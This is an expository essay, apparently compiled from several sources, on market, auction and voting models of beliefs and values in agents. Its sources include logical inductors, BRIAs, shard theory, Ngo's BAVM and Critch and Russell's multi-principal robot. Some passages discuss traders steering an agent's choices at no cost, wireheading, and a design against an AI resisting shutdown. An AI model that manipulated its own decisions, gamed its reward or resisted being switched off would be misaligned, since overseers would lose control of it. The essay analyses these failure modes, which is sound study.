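The author hasn't proved that the poorer side in such a lopsided game will probably never catch up, but is confident of it by analogy with theorems about gamblers who go broke. The argument also assumes that news of past crossings doesn't arrive in an order that favours explosions. With the new limit, the market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by making fast-growing bets on proven sentences. The author claims that every good property in the original paper still holds, but calls the construction hacky and expects a proper solution not to need exploration.

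### Forecasts that make themselves true

The enforcer earns money from a forecast that its own purchases bring about. Other traders can do the same to the agent's disadvantage.

Suppose the agent starts a task each day only if the market prices "I finish today's task" above 50 cents, and always finishes what it starts. Only traders 2 and 3 from the worked example trade these sentences, and each sentence settles before the next day. With the original weights, the first day's price is above 50 cents, so the agent starts and finishes its task, and the price climbs as in the earlier run of true sentences. If we swap the weights, the first day's price is 46.7 cents. The agent doesn't start the task, so the sentence settles as false and the price falls further.

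Either way, the trader with more weight turns out to be right. More traders could then push the first price up to a dollar and the second down to zero, which would make both forecasts perfectly accurate. No efficient trader could exploit either market, but in the second the agent never gets anything done.

We could instead price the outcome conditional on each action, so that the forecast no longer affects what it predicts. A bet on "I finish if I start" should then cost a dollar. But in the second market the agent never starts, so every bet on this is void and a wrong price is never corrected, as with the untried restaurant.

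Void bets also let a trader influence the agent's choice at no cost. Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 70%, while the market prices success at 50 cents given A and 70 cents given B. A trader sells success given B until its price drops to 45 cents, and buys success given A at about 50 cents. The agent then picks A, so the bets on B are void and the trader gains about 10 cents a share on average. This profit ends when the price for A reaches 60 cents, as the logical induction criterion requires, but the price for B can stay at 45 cents.

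Some trading programs on the list will place orders that happen to steer the agent in some direction, and the Budgeter won't stop them if they don't lose money.

A trader that underprices an action the agent often takes loses money each time and eventually uses up its budget. But budgets don't limit a trader's influence through void bets or through bets that come true because the trader placed them.

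They also don't account for how important a decision is. A trader can stay out of the market for a thousand days and then spend its whole budget on a single choice. The most aggressive version of trader 3 in the worked example did something similar. Traders on the other side can profit from such an attack if the bets settle, but they can resist it only with the weight they have that day. If the choice is irreversible, the attacker's reduced influence afterwards doesn't help the agent much.

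### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion for choices instead of beliefs. In each round, the agent picks an option from a finite set and estimates its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward in each round.

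The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward, the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)$$

may be positive for a while, but it must eventually stay below any positive number we choose.

The second condition, called coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this in only finitely many rounds, the agent can ignore it. Otherwise the agent needs a reason for turning it down. There has to be a set *M* of test rounds, in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, and the record of the hypothesis in those rounds,

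$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent turns it down. Here *h*ₜ is the promised reward.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can promise more than the estimate of an agent that always estimates 1. Meeting both is hard because reliable promises force the agent to raise its estimate, and it must then earn what it estimates.

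For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum, which varies, or the value (0 or 1) of a remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the known sum and promises exactly that amount. The reward never falls short of this, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, taking them pays 0.5 on average in the test rounds, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on. For its rewards to match these estimates, the agent has to take the digit when the sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

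The criterion also handles a decision problem that leads a perfect reasoner into contradiction. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it would pick, and the other one would always be better. A BRIA can't get more than 0.5 here, and a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 never overestimates it. So the BRIA learns to take the first option nearly every time.

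Without promises, an unlucky choice of test rounds could mislead the agent. Suppose each round offers several numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One rule picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent mostly tests the first rule when all the numbers are small, that rule will seem worse. With promises, the agent compares each rule's reward only with what the rule promised in those rounds. A rule that picks the largest number and promises that number never falls short of its promise.

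### An auction that meets the criterion

To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In the paper's simplest example, the allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *n* is 1/(*n* × *i*²).

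Suppose a hypothesis has 0.6 in its account and promises 0.9. It bids 0.6, wins, and earns a reward of only 0.2, so it is left with 0.2 plus its allowance. If a rival reliably bids 0.5, this hypothesis can't win again until its allowances rebuild its account.

Whenever the agent overestimates, the excess comes out of the winner's account. No account goes below zero, and only allowances bring in money from outside, so the total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. After a million rounds, that limit is about 24, or 0.000024 per round. Coverage depends on each hypothesis's allowances adding up to infinity over time. If a hypothesis kept promising more than the agent's estimate but stopped winning, its account would grow until it could bid its full promise, and then it would win. So the agent tests the hypothesis again and again, and can keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis loses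 its allowances as fast as they come in.

A logical inductor never readmits a copy that has used up its budget, whereas these allowances keep giving failed hypotheses another chance. They also limit how often the agent follows bad advice. Suppose hypothesis 1 always promises a reward of 1 and delivers 0, while a rival always bids 0.5. Hypothesis 1 loses at least 0.5 each time it is tested, so it can win at most 28 times in a million rounds. An agent that instead explored the same action with a probability of one in a thousand would try it about a thousand times. But the tests never stop, and the theory covers only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't protect against the button that destroys the world.

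A good hypothesis may also take a very long time to receive much allowance. Hypothesis 2 has received a full unit after 31 rounds, hypothesis 3 after about 4,550, and hypothesis 10 only after about 10^43. If we divide by the square root of *n* instead of *n*, hypothesis 10 receives a full unit in about 2,600 rounds, but the bound on the average overestimate after a million rounds rises to about 0.003. The existence proof works with either divisor.

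The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses, because it doesn't have to search for balanced prices. It does have to be slower than they are. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

In exchange, a BRIA gives only one estimate per round and assigns no probabilities to related sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the criterion could also require the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA using a logical inductor with some added randomness.

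### Predictors and other players

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent a closed box and an open box with a small sum in it. The closed box contains a large sum only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open box. A BRIA that repeatedly faces a reliable predictor learns to take only the closed box, because a hypothesis that recommends this and predicts the large sum proves accurate. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking only the closed box.

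A common alternative standard for repeated choices is to minimise regret, the difference between the agent's reward and what the best option would have given. An agent can generally do this only if it randomises in a way its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the rewards depend on *p*, the agent's probability of taking option 1. Option 1 gives 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 gives *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

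*Troll Bridge* notes that an agent that learns only from rewards can cross if it starts optimistic, but may never learn to cross if the troll punishes every experiment. The same seems largely true of a BRIA, since its choices depend on tests rather than proofs about itself.

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.9 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player can guarantee itself 0.2 by always defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves with a fixed move. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern.

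In this construction, both players cooperate in most rounds and estimate a reward of, say, 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9 exceeds this estimate, so the player has to test it, but does so only in rounds when the other player also defects. Each test therefore yields only 0.2, and the hypothesis builds up a bad record that allows the player to reject it.

Methods that minimise regret, by contrast, always end up defecting in this game. But the theorem proves only that the criterion permits cooperation. The construction coordinates the two players' tests in advance, and it could also produce outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

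### Markets that act over several steps

A BRIA gives a hypothesis no credit for a move that leads to reward only later. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a "deep market" that gives such credit. At each step, programs bid for the right to act, again with bids capped by their wealth. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. Suppose one program can open a door and another can collect a prize of 1 behind it. Once the door is open, the second program bids 0.9. This money goes to the first program, which can therefore afford to bid up to 0.9 for the chance to open the door.

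Earlier market-based learning algorithms worked roughly like this. The paper proposes a "wide market", which divides the state of the world into separate goods. Each program has to value only the goods it trades in, much as a trader in a logical inductor can ignore most sentences. The prices of all the goods then have to balance together. Computing such prices is often intractable, and the paper assumes a procedure that finds them.

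The paper describes the main results about logical inductors and BRIAs as precise versions of the efficient-market hypothesis, but it doesn't extend those results to its own markets, and it reports no experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results, in particular a proof that a multi-step market gives the best policy a fair chance.

They also suggest that people could correct any part of such a system by adding a trader that profits if its changes are beneficial, provided that the incentives are right. The trader that drove down the price of option B shows how hard that condition can be to meet. They also propose replacing the reward with a group of "consumers" who bid for the states they want, which might be a way to learn from people who want different things.

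## Can traders stand for competing values inside one agent?

In the markets described so far, values came from outside, as a reward or as a quantity to bet on. But a person can want to stay healthy and also want another drink, and it is natural to picture these wants as rivals. If each want were a trader, the agent's goals might come out of a market the same way its beliefs do. However, it is hard to say how such a trader would earn money, since a value can't turn out to be true.

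### Shards

Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is an account of how values form in a brain or neural network that learns from reward. It describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that are built up by past rewards and triggered by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, so they are more likely to come up again in similar situations.

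Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the process in a baby. The baby moves mostly at random until it brings a lollipop to its tongue, and the sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit. The circuit is too simple to recognise a lollipop. It might just strengthen whatever the brain did in the last 30 seconds but not before. Much of this is twitching, which doesn't lead to more sugar and so doesn't keep getting stronger. A routine that reaches for red discs does, and it can later join with a routine that cries until someone brings the red disc closer.

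According to Udell, an adult's large shards can anticipate one another's effects. Suppose someone turns down a famous law school because she fears it would make her more selfish, even though the salary would serve most of her goals. A fixed utility function doesn't easily explain this. On the shard account, the school would keep rewarding her selfish shard, so her other shards steer her away while they still have enough influence to do so.

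### How far a shard resembles a trader

Shards and traders can both be inactive in most decisions, unlike a utility function, which has to rank every outcome. A shard does nothing until its trigger appears, and a trader places no orders on sentences its rule doesn't cover.

But other shards can also keep a shard inactive. Udell suggests this may explain why some people alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. A coalition of shards steers the person away from anything connected with alcohol, until a reminder gets through and the drinking shard takes over. The closest parallel in a market is the untried restaurant, where the agent's choice not to go voids every bet on the food.

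A shard favours some outcomes over others, whereas a trader's orders don't express any preference. The smallest shards are the most like traders in this respect, because they are only routines that run when a trigger appears, without a plan.

Another difference is that reward increases a shard's influence, whereas a trader's weight never rises. In this respect, a shard is more like a Kelly bettor. The drinking shard can also return after years, as a failed hypothesis can in a BRIA, but a trader that has used up its budget cannot.

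The analogy between traders and values is weakest in how they gain influence. A trader that buys φ gains if φ is true, and a proof of φ doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Reward also depends on a fact, whether sugar has reached the tongue, but that fact doesn't show that lollipops are worth wanting, and as we saw earlier, nothing settles that kind of claim.

People even avoid the reward. Most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuits, and most never take it. Udell's explanation is that heroin would create a powerful new shard that would neglect everything the person's present shards favour. In a market that worked like this, some traders would block a bet from settling because a rival would win it.

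### The BAVM model

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has sketched a model in which traders do have values. He calls it BAVM because traders bet on beliefs, bid for actions, vote on values and merge. He describes the model as messy and mostly a combination of other people's ideas, especially Garrabrant's and Demski's.

The agent contains a prediction market, an auction for actions and an election about values. A trader can take part in all three, using the same money:

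| How a trader earns money | How a trader spends money |
|---|---|
| predicting what the agent will observe | bidding to control the agent's actions for the next *N* steps |
| taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value | voting on which actions get a reward and which states count as valuable |
| | running the computations behind its trades |

New traders keep joining over time, in an order that favours simple ones, as in a logical inductor.

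Because votes cost money, the traders that predict or act well end up shaping the agent's values. They tend to vote for values expressed in concepts they already use. Suppose one trader in a nurse's mind earns money by predicting when patients are about to get upset. Voting to keep patients calm takes little extra computing, because the trader already tracks who is calm. It would have to track hormones too if it voted for low levels of some stress hormone.

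This gives the agent a way to drop values that no longer refer to anything. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo describes a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. When he learns that souls and heaven don't exist, he could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture in this life. In BAVM, a trader that relied on the concept of a soul would earn nothing from its predictions, so fewer and fewer votes would go to saving souls.

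The same rule lets a trader use skill in one field to gain influence in another. A trader that predicts the weather well can spend its winnings on votes about how to treat strangers. Its record is evidence that its concepts fit the weather, but not that its goals are good. BAVM seems plausible as a description of how an agent's values might form. To use it to choose good values, we would need a further argument that good forecasters have good values.

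Merging is the least developed part. Traders that do similar computations can save money by becoming one trader, but Ngo doesn't know how this would work and suspects it depends on the details of each trader. He expects the result to be a few large worldviews that cover everything, even if the original traders were narrow.

### Objections to the model

One reader worried that a trader that both acts and bets might do best by causing as much chaos as possible, of a kind only it can predict. For example, it could win control of the agent's hand and tap out a sequence that looks random but follows its own program. Other traders would price each tap at 50 cents, and it would buy the right side every time. The market has a partial defence, because the trader can only win money from traders that bet on the taps, and those that keep doing so run out of money.

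Another reader suspected that the model's payments for actions are circular. A trader earns money when its action raises the agent's expected future value, but that expectation seems to depend on market prices, which the same trader can move. The trader could take a useless action, buy shares in "this will turn out well" to raise the expectation, and be paid for the increase.

The longest exchange was about wireheading, where an agent finds a way to get its reward without doing what the reward was for. A trader could become rich, vote for a reward that it can earn easily, and then keep earning it. Ngo replied that something like this happens to people, such as when someone falls into a cult and then looks for evidence that the cult is right. He thought a model of real agents should allow for it, but he listed some things that make it harder.

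One limit on a rich trader is that competition raises the price of actions. If an easy task brings a reward of 1, every trader will want to do it. If rivals bid 0.95 for the chance, the rich trader can profit by at most 0.05. To do better, it has to reward something that only it can achieve, which is harder.

Spending on votes could also have diminishing returns. In quadratic voting, which Ngo mentions as a possibility, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars. A trader with 100 dollars can buy 10 votes, while a hundred traders with one dollar each can buy 100 votes in total.

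Other traders also keep earning money by predicting what the agent observes. The rich trader could stop this by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens, which Ngo compares to depression. But most other traders would vote against the dark room, so this works only for a trader that already has a large share of the money.

The critic thought the argument about prices was too optimistic, because a trader with most of the money can pick a task that everyone finds easy and keep outbidding the others. The critic saw only two real remedies, forced exploration and giving money to other traders at random, but disliked both.

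The critic welcomed diminishing returns, even though they would slow down good new ideas. But diminishing returns conflict with another part of the model, because quadratic voting would discourage traders from merging and reward them for splitting. Two traders with 50 dollars each can buy about 14 votes between them, but only 10 if they merge. A rich trader that split into a hundred small ones would have ten times as many votes. Ngo says he doesn't yet know the best way to combine the votes.

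The critic also argued that a model should separate external reward from the bargaining between the agent's parts, because in real learning the reward shapes the agent during training and then stops, while the bargaining continues and nothing outside the agent controls it. Ngo would represent the external reward as a subsidy. For example, people seem to have an inborn detector for social status, which we could model as a trader that cares about status and receives a lot of money.

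Subsidising traders seems a good way to fit cravings into the model, because a subsidised trader keeps its votes however badly it predicts. But whatever sets the subsidies, whether evolution or a designer, then determines much of what the agent will value, and the market does not influence that.

### Voting instead of trading

Ngo has developed these ideas into what he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent is a coalition of subagents, or parts with their own goals. He wants rules under which no subagent gains by misrepresenting its beliefs or goals. He recommends a market for making predictions and an auction, like the one for BRIAs, for choosing actions. He recommends voting on values because nothing would settle bets about them.

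Ngo favours random ballot, a voting rule in which each subagent votes for an option and a lottery picks one, with chances in proportion to the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each gets 1 from its own favourite, 0 from the other's favourite, and 0.8 from a compromise. Each can expect 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.8 for certain if both vote for the compromise. However, Ngo points out that a subagent can gain by starting from an extreme position and winning larger concessions for giving it up.

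### A committee with vetoes

Subagents can also work together without votes or money if each has a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and that one for a pizza with both. But they will never swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse, because one member would veto the swap.

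No utility function over pizzas describes this behaviour. If the two single-topping pizzas had equal utility, the committee would be indifferent between them and would switch for the slightest incentive, but it prefers to keep whichever it has. Even so, nobody can exploit it by leading it in a circle and charging for each swap, because it never returns to a pizza it has given up.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

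A market resembles such a committee because every trader can refuse a trade that would leave it worse off. The traders will therefore never agree to move wealth from some of them to others for nothing. Two markets with identical prices can later hold different assets if wealth is distributed differently among their traders. If an agent's values worked like this, it might want different things on two identical occasions, depending on which traders had done well in between. Wentworth suggests that people are like this, but his argument covers only choices whose outcomes are certain, and he left the case of uncertain outcomes open.

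### Why the members might sign a contract

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee loses nothing, and credited Nate Soares with the objection that changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses a second pizza example, in which John and David value five pizzas as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
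| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they could get there in two steps if each gave up his veto.

The contract has to be fair to both, and Wentworth and Lorell use a lottery to make it so. Suppose that over 100 evenings (the numbers are made up), they can swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy on 40 evenings and an anchovy pizza for pepperoni on the other 60. With vetoes, they eat 40 mushroom pizzas and 60 anchovy. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of two thirds, they eat 60 anchovy pizzas and 40 pepperoni on average. John's average total rises from 140 to 180, and David's from 220 to 260.

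Once the lottery has decided who keeps a veto, a single ranking describes the pair's choices. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents with vetoes generally have a reason to keep signing contracts until they act like one agent with one utility function. They apply the same reasoning to financial markets, which most economists think have no overall utility function. If the reasoning holds for a market without one, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

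This is an intuitive argument, not a full proof. John and David ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign an agreement. They also have to agree on which offers are likely to come.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes that conclusion. The dispute matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using missing preferences to design an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. If such an AI had a reason to fill in its preferences, the design might not last.

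Petersen proves that an agent can leave some pairs of options unranked and still never follow a plan when a better one was available, as long as it compares whole plans instead of single swaps. Suppose one agent has the preferences that John and David share. It has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, then swap that for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so it rules out ending up with mushroom. It may end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, without having to rank them.

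One critic replied that the agent still narrows down its preferences under this rule, but does so all at once when it picks a plan. The proof seems to answer the objection for a single agent, but it helps a committee less. John has no reason to accept anchovy in place of mushroom unless he trusts David to accept pepperoni afterwards, so they still need something like a contract.

### Does a value that predicts badly keep a say?

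John and David's lottery may fail if they disagree about the coming offers, but people who disagree about facts can bet on them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for several people with different beliefs and goals. In its example, a robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

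If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27. Critch and Russell show that a robot can't follow the second policy by maximising a sum of the two utilities with fixed weights. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem supports using fixed weights, but it assumes that everyone has the same beliefs.

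They then prove what the robot has to do in general, if no other policy is to be better for one person without being worse for the other. At every step it must maximise

$$w_A\,P_A(\text{observations})\,E_A[U_A] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(\text{observations})\,E_B[U_B]$$

Here *w* is a person's starting weight, *P* is the probability the person originally gave to what the robot has observed, and *E*[*U*] is the utility the person would now expect. If Alice and Bob start out equal and the first cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Two Kelly bettors who held Alice's and Bob's beliefs and started with equal wealth would also have 90% and 10% of the money after betting on that cake's color.

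We can compare this with other ways of combining the two sets of wishes by extending the example to ten cakes. Suppose the colours are red, red, green, red, green, red, red, green, red, green, and that utilities add up over the days. One alternative is Nash bargaining, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which we take to be no cake for either. Another is a random ballot in which each person's chance of winning equals their share of the money in a Kelly market. This is roughly how wealth would work if it bought votes in proportion.

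| Method | What each expects from the first cake | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed, equal weights | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Nash bargaining over each cake once they have seen it | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Nash bargaining over all ten cakes in advance | 27 | 300 | 0 |
| Random ballot weighted by wealth | 24.6 | 289 | 11 |

Bargaining in advance gives the same result as Critch and Russell's rule with equal starting weights, because the bargain includes every bet that both sides like. The red cakes are ahead throughout, so Alice gets all ten. She gets them for being less wrong than Bob, though she isn't a good forecaster either, since only six cakes in ten were red.

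Bob still has a little influence after the tenth cake. His weight is 1/81 of Alice's, so the robot would side with him on a question that mattered more than 81 times as much to him as to her. He would lose all influence only if he had been certain that something wouldn't happen and it did. Fixed weights would keep his influence from shrinking, but he and Alice would then have to give up a bet they both wanted.

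For values inside one mind, the choice between these methods depends on whether the values have their own beliefs. Udell allows for both possibilities. Shards that share circuits for recognising things also share a picture of the world, so they have nothing to bet about and fixed weights are fine. Shards with separate circuits may make different predictions, and can gain from betting as Alice and Bob do.

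A trader that stands for a value but forecasts poorly could also decline to bet and adopt another trader's forecasts. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the value would then keep its weight, because only misplaced confidence reduces it. But in BAVM, votes and computation cost money, so a trader that never earned any would lose its influence unless it received a subsidy.

### Promises between parts of a mind

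By the tenth cake, Bob has a strong reason to back out of the deal. Critch and Russell recognise that such a deal works only if both sides remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled. Ngo also makes this a main objection to merging subagents into one weighted sum. Subagents can lie about what they want beforehand, and whoever loses has an incentive to leave.

The parts of a mind can't hand a decision to an outside party, the way two people can hand one to a robot that neither controls. *Coalitional agency* suggests that an agent might keep its old promises out of a concern for symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Such reasoning lets early goals keep much of their influence, even after cleverer parts of the mind develop. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does.

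In a market weighted by wealth, by contrast, the traders standing for those childhood goals would have lost their money to better forecasters long ago. Ngo thinks an older self can usually honour the goals with a small share of its resources, because it has far more than the child did. He admits the idea is speculative. It assumes that parts of a mind understand their situation well enough to bargain, and an early self can rarely foresee whether a later one will keep a promise that has come to require a large sacrifice.

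### Evidence from trained networks

No experiment seems to have found a market of values inside a trained network. Udell wrote in 2022 that the experimental work on shard theory was still to be done, and that the theory would probably turn out to be wrong. One puzzle for the theory is that people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, even though an inborn reward circuit shouldn't get better at assigning credit.

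In 2019, Wentworth was willing to bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several separate optimisers negotiating with one another rather than just one, but nobody can yet run this test. In an artificial network, finding several influences triggered by different contexts would not be enough, because ordinary habits would look the same. Researchers would also have to show that when one part of the network predicts better, it gains influence over choices unrelated to its predictions.
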